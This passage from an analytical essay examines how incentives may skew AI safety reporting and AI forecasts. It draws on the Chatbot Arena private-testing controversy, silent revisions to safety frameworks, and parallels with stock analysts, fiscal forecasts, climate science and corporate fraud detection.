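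The argument fails when customers can't tell whether a company ran the test. Suppose only half of all companies run it, so for every three like these there are three that never did, whose models would also have averaged 60. The companies with 90 and 60 publish. The silent group now contains the company with 30 and the three untested ones, so customers expect a silent company to score

(30 + 60 + 60 + 60) / 4 = 52.5.

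The company with 30 therefore looks much safer if it says nothing. The rarer the test, the closer its apparent score gets to 60.

A government that publishes statistics on a fixed calendar can't withhold a figure unnoticed, because everybody knows when it is due. Outsiders seldom know which tests an AI company ran. In METR's pilot, readers couldn't tell a company that had left silently from one that had never joined. When METR later added notes about redactions, readers could at least see that something was missing.

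Customers also have to notice when a developer publishes no safety tests. Two writers on an AI forum argued in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that a leading model had been released with no published safety tests. They were embarrassed by how long they had taken to notice, and at first thought nobody else had pointed it out.

### Private entries on a public leaderboard

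Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Companies advertise high rankings, so they have a strong reason to care how their models rank.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could enter many versions of an unreleased model on Chatbot Arena under false names, see the scores and choose which version to release. Meta had 27 such versions on the site shortly before it launched Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google had ten in the first three months of that year. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

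This raises scores even if the versions are identical. Suppose luck in the voting gives each score a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points too high on average. When the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, one scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four rival models ranked between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores were within the normal margin of error. They were, but a company that can keep the higher of two scores benefits from the error. LMArena had a better case on the size of the effect. It estimated that 50 private tests would raise a score by about 11 points, and that this gain would disappear as people voted on the released model. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but their figures were inconsistent (about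 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another), and LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores themselves. Many of the researchers also worked at Cohere, which competes on LMArena's leaderboard.

Collecting more votes doesn't remove the advantage a company gets from choosing among versions that really differ. Two variants of another model in the study scored 1,059 and 1,097. LMArena thinks it is good that private tests help companies find their best model, and often it is, but the version that wins the most votes may not be the best at anything else. Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry was a special version that it had tuned to please voters, and Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's complaint that Meta should have made this clearer. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times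 that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

The operator also pointed out that it publishes scores only for models that companies release, so a company can't simply report its highest private score. Willison found this disappointing. A company can still get much the same result by releasing whichever version scored highest.

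Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is a partial improvement. It commits Arena to keep testing any public model it starts testing and to publish the score. If a company tested the model privately first, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. These rules address lucky scores and companies that might withdraw a released model after a bad start. But companies can still test several private versions and see the results without publishing them, although Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score.

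### Which safety results companies leave out

*Responsible AI* (2026), part of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, found that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but that results on safety, fairness and similar benchmarks remain sparse. According to AI News, the index's table of these benchmarks is mostly empty, and only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, has reported results on more than two of them. An empty cell could mean that the company ran no test, ran a different one or withheld a result it disliked.

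In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models. They scored each report from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, but did not cover dangers such as biological weapons. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while outside studies averaged 2.64. The comparison is a little unfair to developers, because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for these subjects, so those studies could hardly score zero.

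The trend is stronger evidence. The average score for environmental costs was 2.25 among models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 three years later. Some of this decline reflects a changing mix of developers, but individual companies also reported less than before. They had already shown they could measure these costs, so difficulty alone can't explain why they reported less.

The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that companies didn't want to look bad on the environment, "so they just don't report anything". Another said that, given the political climate, bias is "something we downplay". These are unusually direct admissions of self-censorship, though ten interviews can't show how common it is.

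A company can also leave out half of a result. Suppose a model answers 80% of dangerous questions correctly without its safeguards but refuses 95% of them with the safeguards on. The first figure shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy, and the second what an ordinary customer could do. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, found that most companies report tests under only one of these conditions.

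Outsiders could fill some of these gaps by testing the models, but companies' terms of service often forbid it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review of seven leading developers, none of which fully protected independent researchers from being banned or sued.

### Have AI companies fixed rules in advance?

Safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, are the main attempt so far to fix rules in advance. Companies set their own thresholds in these frameworks, and setting a threshold in advance helps only if it stays the same or readers can see when it changes.

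In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of these frameworks. For eight of the revisions, companies published some account of what changed. In those accounts, they failed to clearly identify 64% of the material changes, including 30% that they did not mention even vaguely. Across all twelve revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

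Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that sped up research "substantially", and gave doubling as an example. It removed the example in a revision, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. Without a number, nobody can do the kind of calculation that let METR place Anthropic at 1.97 against a threshold of two.

Zhu's percentages are less certain than they look, because AI models did much of the coding, Zhu settled the disagreements, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change clearly or only in part. The finding that companies say less about weakenings is more reliable, since it held in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes. It doesn't prove concealment, because whoever writes the announcement may be more interested in what is new.

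The Future of Life Institute also concluded that the largest companies had weakened key commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI and so has an interest in alarming findings, but Zhu reached a similar conclusion by comparing the texts line by line.

Zhu suggests that the law should require companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. California requires only a justification, and the European Union's code of practice calls for signatories to log how and why a framework changed. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

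Few AI developers seem to register individual tests in advance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks companies to say what results would have changed their conclusion. It gives full credit only to reports that also state whether the company registered these criteria beforehand, in public or with a credible outsider. In July 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) still proposed registration as a reform. The closest thing to registration at a leading company may be OpenAI's pilot with Apollo, which began with four stated claims, though OpenAI and Apollo now disagree about how much Apollo gets to examine.

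Academic researchers have shown that registration is practical even for models that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) concerns researchers who use AI models in their studies and can keep changing the settings until they get the result they want. In March 2026 its authors registered their whole method and their rules for which future models they would test, then tested six models that came out later. An AI company could likewise register a safety test and its threshold before it finishes training a model.

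Developers test their models constantly during training, so registering every test would be impractical. A more practical rule would require them to register only the tests that decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and to report each result or explain why there is none. A government testing body could keep the list private if the details were dangerous. A company could still try a test in secret and register it only if it expected to pass, so the testing body would need to choose some of the tests itself.

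## Forecasters' incentives: optimism, alarm and staying with the crowd

A distorted forecast can be harder to detect than a hidden test result. A hidden result leaves evidence, such as a log or an employee who remembers running the test, but a forecaster may never have written down the number she believed. Forecasters might misreport what they believe because optimistic forecasters get promoted, because their funders hope for a particular answer, or because they are afraid of being wrong alone. Researchers can seldom detect this in a single forecast, so they look for patterns across thousands.

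### Stock analysts

Brokerage firms employ analysts to predict how much companies will earn. Accurate forecasts help the firm's clients invest, but optimistic ones help the firm sell shares and win business from those companies. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 firms between 1983 and 2000. They couldn't see what analysts were paid, so they tracked moves between firms, counting a move from a small regional firm to Goldman Sachs, for example, as a step up.

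Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down. Even with accuracy held constant, analysts who often forecast above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. If an ordinary analyst had a 2% chance of moving up in a given year, an equally accurate optimist would have a chance of nearly 4%.

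The rewards changed with the firm's interests, which is hard to explain by other qualities that optimists may have had and employers liked, such as charm. When an analyst covered a company whose new shares her own firm had sold to investors, accuracy did less to protect her from moving down and optimism did more. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock boom of the late 1990s than before it. Optimism seems to have mattered more, though the evidence for this is slightly weaker.

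Analysts also need company managers to talk to them. Ke and Yu (2006) found results consistent with analysts biasing their forecasts to get better access to managers' private information, whether or not their employer did investment banking. METR similarly needs AI companies' goodwill.

Forecasters are sometimes rewarded for consistency rather than optimism. *Analyst Forecast Consistency* found that analysts whose errors were steady were less likely to be demoted, and that some deliberately forecast too low to make their errors steadier. An investor can correct for a forecaster who is always 5% too low, but not for one who is 10% too high one year and 10% too low the next.

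Fear of standing alone instead pulls a forecast towards whatever other people are predicting. Suppose a new analyst expects a company to do much better than the consensus forecast, and thinks she has a 60% chance of being right. If she is wrong alone, she has a 30% chance of losing her job, compared with 5% if she is wrong along with everybody else. Publishing what she believes therefore gives her a 0.4 × 30%, or 12%, risk of losing her job. Copying the consensus lowers that risk to 0.6 × 5%, or 3%, even though she thinks the consensus is probably wrong.

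*Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for bold forecasts, even when the forecasts were equally accurate. This gave inexperienced analysts a reason to stay close to the consensus, and they did so more than experienced analysts.

### Government forecasts of growth and budgets

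A finance minister who wants to cut taxes benefits from a forecast that the economy will grow fast enough to pay for the cuts. In 2001 the White House forecast budget surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped persuade Congress to pass long-term tax cuts. The ten-year outlook soon changed to a $5 trillion deficit.

Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts from 33 countries with what happened. On average, governments were too optimistic, and more so the further ahead they forecast.

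| Years ahead | Budget balance too high by | Yearly growth too high by |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 percentage points |
| Two | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 percentage points |
| Three | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 percentage points |

Honest forecasters also make bigger mistakes about the distant future, but some of their forecasts should be too high and others too low, so the errors should roughly cancel out over time. Frankel thinks the bias grows because greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking.

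Some of the apparent optimism may be bad luck. Many of the European records run only from 2001 to 2009, so they end in a financial crisis that few people foresaw. An honest forecast made in 2006 would look far too optimistic by 2009. Comparisons between countries are better evidence, because the crisis hit nearly all of them. Members of the euro had promised to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, and their forecasts became especially optimistic in booms. For each percentage point that output was above trend, their three-year budget forecasts were too optimistic by a further 0.5% of GDP.

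*Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* adds that every year until the 2010 crisis, most euro countries with deficits above 3% forecast that their deficits would fall back below the limit. A government could satisfy the rule on paper by changing its forecast instead of its budget. Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research has the same weakness because it depends partly on the progress the company expects.

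Governments make pessimistic forecasts when that suits them. Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then overestimated them for a decade after strengthening its budget rules, perhaps to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target. *Fiscal forecast errors* describes such pessimism as a safety margin and notes that the evidence on official bias is mixed.

Many countries have responded by creating a fiscal council, a public body independent of the finance ministry that makes or checks official forecasts. In the European Union, countries with a council have overestimated their budget balances by about 0.7% of GDP less than countries without one. The difference for growth forecasts is little more than 0.1 percentage points. Countries that set up councils may already have been more careful forecasters. After allowing for each country's usual bias and for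 shocks that hit all countries in the same year, the estimated effect on budget forecasts is about as large, but too uncertain to rule out chance.

Fiscal councils may improve budget forecasts more than growth forecasts because outsiders publish fewer budget forecasts. Banks and international bodies publish their own growth forecasts, so a ministry that strays far from them will stand out. Few outsiders have the data to make a good budget forecast, just as few have the data to forecast what an unreleased AI model will be able to do.

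### Independent but wrong: Chile and Britain

Since 2000 Chile has based its budget on the revenue it would collect if the economy and the price of copper, its main export, were at their normal levels. Ministers could easily abuse this by calling every boom normal, so two panels of outside experts decide what normal is. When copper prices soared between 2003 and 2008, the government saved most of the money and became very unpopular. When recession came in 2009, it had plenty to spend, and its popularity recovered.

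Frankel credits these arrangements with keeping Chile's forecasts free of optimism. The government's one-year-ahead forecasts underestimated its budget balance by an average of 1.4% of GDP. But that average covers 1977 to 2009, and the panels didn't exist until 2000, so something else must have kept the forecasts low for most of the period. The 1.4% error is also seven times as large as the average bias across the 33 countries, which was toward optimism. Chile avoided the rosy forecasts the reform was meant to prevent, but its forecasts weren't especially accurate.

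In Frankel's data, Britain's three-year budget forecasts had been too optimistic by about 3% of GDP. In 2010 the government gave the job of forecasting to a new independent body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), but ministers could still ignore it. On 6 September 2022 the OBR sent the new chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, a draft forecast and offered to update it. He didn't take up the offer, and on 23 September he announced about £45 billion a year in tax cuts without publishing any forecast. Government bond prices fell so sharply that the Bank of England had to intervene, and Kwarteng lost his job within a month.

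Investors were reacting to the tax cuts as well as to the missing OBR forecast, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But investors did notice that the forecast was missing, because they were used to seeing one alongside a budget. Under a 2024 law, the OBR must produce its own assessment if a government announces large permanent tax or spending changes without asking for one.

Yet year after year, the OBR predicted that growth in British productivity, the amount workers produce in an hour, would soon move closer to its rate before the 2008 crisis. Mostly it didn't, and in November 2025 the OBR cut its forecast again. Many private forecasters made the same mistake. Independence removes one reason to be optimistic, but a forecaster under no pressure can still be too optimistic for more than a decade.

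Politicians can also exploit the rules an independent forecaster has to follow. Frankel notes that American politicians have put false expiry dates on tax cuts they publicly said they meant to extend, so that the Congressional Budget Office had to forecast a smaller loss of revenue.

### Caution in climate science

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists err "on the side of least drama", contrary to the accusation of alarmism often made by opponents of climate policy. They acknowledged that assessments had sometimes overestimated the main features of global warming, but said that underestimates had been more common. Their cases include the loss of ozone over the Arctic and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

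"Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?" (2013) suggests that the scientific values of restraint, scepticism and moderation are partly responsible for climate scientists' tendency to make predictions that are too cautious. A scientist who holds these values may ask for more proof of a dramatic result than of a dull one. She may also leave out what she can't calculate. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a range for sea-level rise that left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, because nobody could model it well. Readers who took the range at face value were in effect assuming that the acceleration would be zero. A forecaster who counts only the AI dangers that somebody has measured would make the same mistake about the rest.

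A list of cases in which scientists were too cautious doesn't show which way they lean on average, since someone could also list cases in which they exaggerated. Some critics also see pressure towards drama. In 2023 the climate scientist Patrick Brown published a study of wildfires in *Nature*, then wrote that he had left out causes other than climate change to improve his chances of getting published. According to Grist, he wanted to say that climate change "is real and is important, but it's not everything." The journal's editor rejected Brown's accusation and said that its reviewers had asked about the omitted causes.

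Scientists could be pushed towards both drama and caution, depending on where they publish. Journal editors have room for only a few papers and may prefer striking ones, while an international assessment needs many scientists to agree on each sentence, which favours the mildest version. If so, AI forecasts by a single author may tend to be dramatic, and the averages of large panels may tend to be cautious.

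### Which way incentives push AI forecasts

People who argue that incentives inflate AI forecasts point first to money. A chief executive who predicts that AI will soon do most office work is also telling investors how big the market will be. Research groups whose donors fear AI have the same reason as evaluators to sound alarmed. Journalists would rather report that something will happen in two years than in forty. Large companies might gain from fear of AI if it led to licensing rules that small competitors couldn't afford to follow.

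Some public predictions fit this account. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises a survey in which a large panel of experts expected less than the leaders of AI companies, who had forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only one had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. However, the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, which are seldom modest.

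The opposite argument is that incentives discourage forecasts of rapid change. A company about to release a model has reason to say that any serious danger is years away, and a publicly traded one may not want to predict rules that would delay its products. Ministers who are counting on AI for economic growth don't welcome warnings of catastrophe. An academic who predicts superhuman machines within five years risks ridicule from her colleagues when she makes the forecast, and more ridicule if it proves wrong. If she predicts them in forty years, she will probably have retired before anyone can check the forecast.

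People who forecast rapid AI progress do face ridicule. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that when he argued in March 2025 that AI might match humans by 2030, many readers accused him of believing company hype. That July the former Google chief Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but Schmidt was one of the few people to get it right.

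Separating forecasts of AI's ability from forecasts of its danger resolves much of the conflict between the two cases. A company has reason to exaggerate ability and understate danger, while a campaign group has reason to exaggerate both. Only the forecasts of ability have a useful track record, because they can be checked much sooner.

### How the forecasts turned out

A forecasting tournament in the summer of 2022 brought together 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Several concerned AI, including four about its performance on well-known tests. Three of these covered mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading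 long texts (QuALITY), and the fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| What happened | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

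These four errors show that both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, especially the superforecasters. They aren't separate failures, because anyone who underestimated AI in general would have been wrong on all four.

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, as described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

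The panel's next miss became apparent even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers an April and May 2026 survey on the longest software tasks, measured in human working time, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, about double the record when the survey opened.

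Todd's newer comparison, from October 2026, gives the same picture.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd: AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2024: AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

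Company leaders' forecasts were slightly too early. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually happened in six to eighteen. This assessment is much more favorable than AI Forecast Ledger's score, partly because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true four months late as a miss. Such a prediction is still a good forecast for somebody deciding how soon to prepare.

Todd has a stake in this argument because he co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on the dangers of AI. But he publishes his own failures, and the Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern. Most forecasters were also right about one important subject, expecting AI to have little visible effect on employment and economic growth by now.

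### Why a miss doesn't reveal its motive

The record rules out hype as the dominant influence on most experts' forecasts of AI ability, but it doesn't establish that pressure has been holding those forecasts down, because it doesn't show that anyone deliberately gave a lower forecast than they believed.

The tournament's other results suggest that forecasters were not generally afraid of dramatic predictions. The same superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Experts predicted faster progress than superforecasters in both green technology and AI, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen. One explanation is that people expect more of a technology they know well,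 whether or not they benefit from doing so.

Groups with different interests have also made similar mistakes. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030. Computer scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers gave broadly similar answers, as did superforecasters and the public. Because the public made the error too, share prices and research grants can't easily explain it. It looks more like the agreement among foreign intelligence services about Iraq's weapons, where people with different interests shared the same assumptions.

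The panelists' written reasons also support this. Some noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Others doubted that models trained on known techniques could invent new ones. Some distrusted a hint from the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one, which was sensible given the company's commercial interest. Several pointed out that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. A panelist who gave a low number for that reason was accounting for the delay and may have judged AI's abilities accurately.

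The company leaders' errors are just as hard to interpret. The leaders had a financial reason to predict fast progress, but people who already believed in fast progress were also more likely to start AI companies. The leaders' access to unreleased models should have made their forecasts better than anyone else's. Exaggeration and inside knowledge could together have produced a forecast that was only a little too early.

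To separate motive from error, researchers need to see how forecasts change when incentives change. Hong and Kubik compared analysts whose firms had sold shares for a company with analysts whose firms hadn't. Researchers could ask an AI company's staff the same question twice, once for publication and once in confidence. A consistent gap between the answers would measure distortion directly.

Forecasts of danger are harder still. In a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Many of these researchers earn their living by advancing AI, so donors' fears can't readily explain their answers, though worried researchers may have been more likely to take part. Forecasters who underestimate what AI can do don't necessarily underestimate the harm it will cause. In the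 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to how dangerous they thought AI was.

### Disclosure, anonymity and scoring

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, but readers often learn little from it. On the first page of his paper, Frankel states that he has disclosed a financial relationship of potential relevance, but readers have to look elsewhere to find out what it is. Even full disclosure can backfire. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore ran an experiment in which advisers earned more if other people overestimated the value of a jar of coins. When the advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and their listeners didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

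A list of past payments also leaves out the job a forecaster hopes to get next. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* examined analysts who forecast banks' earnings. When a bank might one day hire them, their first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic and their last relatively pessimistic, which would make it easier for the bank to beat expectations. They didn't do this for banks that were unlikely to hire them. The pattern grew stronger after a 2003 settlement in which American regulators stopped large investment banks from tying analysts' pay to banking business. Losing that reward seems to have made the prospect of a job more important to analysts. AI forecasters move between nonprofits, governments and AI companies, so they face the same temptation.

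Anonymity deals more directly with the fear of standing alone. In 1993 the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings, and Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that officials voiced less disagreement afterwards. An anonymous forecaster can disagree safely, but she gets no credit for being right, and readers can't check whether she has a stake in the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys offer a good compromise. The institute quotes panelists' reasons without naming them but can trace who predicted what, so it can later check who was accurate.

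Scoring gives people a reason to be honest, provided the formula is right. A common one, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance. If she says so, her expected score is

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21.

If she says 10%, it rises to

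0.3 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.25.

The expected penalty for shading a forecast is always the square of the amount, here 0.2², or 0.04. For shading by 5 points, it would be only 0.0025, one-sixteenth as much. A forecaster who wants to please an employer can therefore move her number a little with almost no harm to her expected score.

Scoring forecasts against results can have little effect when forecasters' employers want something other than accuracy. Companies report their earnings every quarter, so everyone can see which stock analysts were right. Accuracy helped analysts' careers, but so did optimism. Governments learn each year how far off their budget forecasts were, and many still kept making the same error.

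Scores can also mislead if the organisers choose poor questions. When no fact can settle a question, the Forecasting Research Institute sometimes asks its panelists to predict what the panel itself will believe in a few years, which rewards them for guessing the crowd's opinion. Readers discussing the institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that it had presented one such result as a direct forecast about AI, and the institute corrected it.

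The people who evaluate forecasters have interests too. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the Forecasting Research Institute had made superforecasters sound too confident that AI would soon beat them. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up, although the comparison relied on human forecasts from 2024. A company that trains an AI forecaster might also care a great deal about what it predicts, even though the AI has no career to protect.

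Scoring forecasters on their accuracy helps least with the most important forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposed tournaments that would hold people accountable for short-term accuracy, to improve judgements about threats to humanity. So far the 2022 tournament hasn't supported that hope, since its most accurate forecasters didn't share any particular view of those threats. Combining forecasts did help, as the median was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it didn't clearly beat simply extending the current trend. The tournament's next large batch of questions comes due in 2030.

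## Whether the history carries over to AI

Governments already use older industries as a guide to AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, drew on the history of the internet, consumer products and energy to advise the state's governor, and recommended an approach of "trust but verify". Applied to the people who report on AI's dangers, the argument from history runs as follows:

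1. When reporters have depended on somebody with a stake in the answer, their reports have shifted in that party's favour.
2. The people who report on AI's dangers depend on such parties.
3. Nothing about AI cancels the effect.
4. So reports on AI's dangers have probably shifted too.

The first premise is false if it means that pressure always changes reports. Georgiou's deficit figure and the Venezuela memo both stayed almost unchanged under heavy pressure. The weaker claim that pressure shifts reports on average is enough for the argument, but then the conclusion is also about averages and can't show that any particular report is distorted.

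### Are famous failures a fair sample?

Most of the cases people remember are scandals. An auditor who resists pressure from a client and reports honestly causes no scandal, so a list of scandals makes distortion look more common than it is. The list also omits distortion that nobody discovered, which makes distortion look rarer.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud stays hidden. When Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its other clients, about a fifth of large American listed companies, had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors searched them for similar frauds. The paper compares how often frauds that had begun before the collapse came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies.

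Suppose investigators find fraud at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies. If the two groups were equally dishonest to begin with, ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of frauds, and it may catch fewer because the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients probably missed some too. The researchers' best estimate was a third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Their main assumption, that the two groups were equally dishonest, is reasonable because earlier studies had found that Andersen's clients were no more likely than others to misstate their accounts.

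The same calculation implies that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in a given year, and that most of this fraud goes undetected. Milder misreporting is much more common. In an average year, 41% of companies misstated their accounts, excluding clerical errors. An overconfident sentence in an AI risk report is closer to this milder misreporting than to fraud.

Studies that didn't start from scandals are a better answer to the problem of biased samples. Two such studies, the Gujarat experiment and Turner's study of antidepressants, found large shifts. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) summarises similar comparisons. Scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer, and reviewers funded by the soda industry were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar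 and obesity.

Those comparisons don't prove that money changed anyone's mind. A company can pick researchers who already favour its position and not interfere with their work, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial selection". The published evidence still shifts, even though none of those researchers distorts anything. The organisers of Team B had a similar effect when they chose its members.

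There is less evidence from social media research, the field closest to AI. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that only one in five prominent papers disclosed any ties to industry, although such ties were widespread. Research with industry ties favoured some topics over others, which shows influence over what gets studied. The study didn't test whether this research also reached conclusions more favourable to industry than other work on the same topic.

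### How far evaluators depend on AI companies

The second premise is strongest for unreleased models, which evaluators can see only with the company's cooperation. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators may also narrow their tests or soften their conclusions for fear of being sued.

Anybody can test a model that is already on sale, and many people do. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for *Evaluation Cards* and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. That party was usually someone other than the model's developer. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of the pairs on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks for AI agents.

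Public safety scores therefore depend on the companies less than the premise suggests. But the most serious claims in risk reports are about things a public benchmark can't measure, such as how a company's staff use an unreleased model and whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved.

Second opinions would be useful even on public benchmarks. In 52% of 181 cases where different organisations had published comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Differences in how people ran the tests could explain many of these gaps, but a reader with only one score wouldn't know the gap existed.

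### Looking powerful and looking safe

An AI company benefits when customers think its systems are powerful and regulators think they are safe. These two motives usually affect different claims, so the company can overstate what its systems do and understate their risks, just as a drug company can exaggerate a drug's benefits while playing down its side effects. When both motives affect the same claim, it isn't obvious which way the company's reports will lean.

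Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how Meta's researchers used a lenient statistical standard when studying whether its platform improved well-being. They accepted a result if chance alone would produce one like it less than 10% of the time. In studies of possible harm to the 2020 election, Meta's researchers and outside collaborators used a stricter standard. They found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, but treated the result as too weak to count, although it would have met the standard used in the well-being study. The stricter standard is good practice when a study tests many outcomes at once, so the election researchers may well have been right to use it. But a company that applies a stricter standard to harms than to benefits will make its product look better than it is.

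Some claims about AI both promote a product and raise alarm about it. A high score for finding software flaws attracts security firms and worries governments. It is then unclear whether the company was under pressure to overstate or understate the result, so a reader has to ask which audience it was trying to impress.

Evaluators can also overstate or understate risk. If they share the outlook of company staff, as Kalkar and colleagues fear, and both groups think mainly about catastrophe, they may exaggerate the risk of catastrophe and overlook everyday harms.

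### Rivals, leaks and reputation

A company that slants its reports may get caught, because leaks do expose fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, more than journalists (13%), auditors (10%) or the financial regulator (7%).

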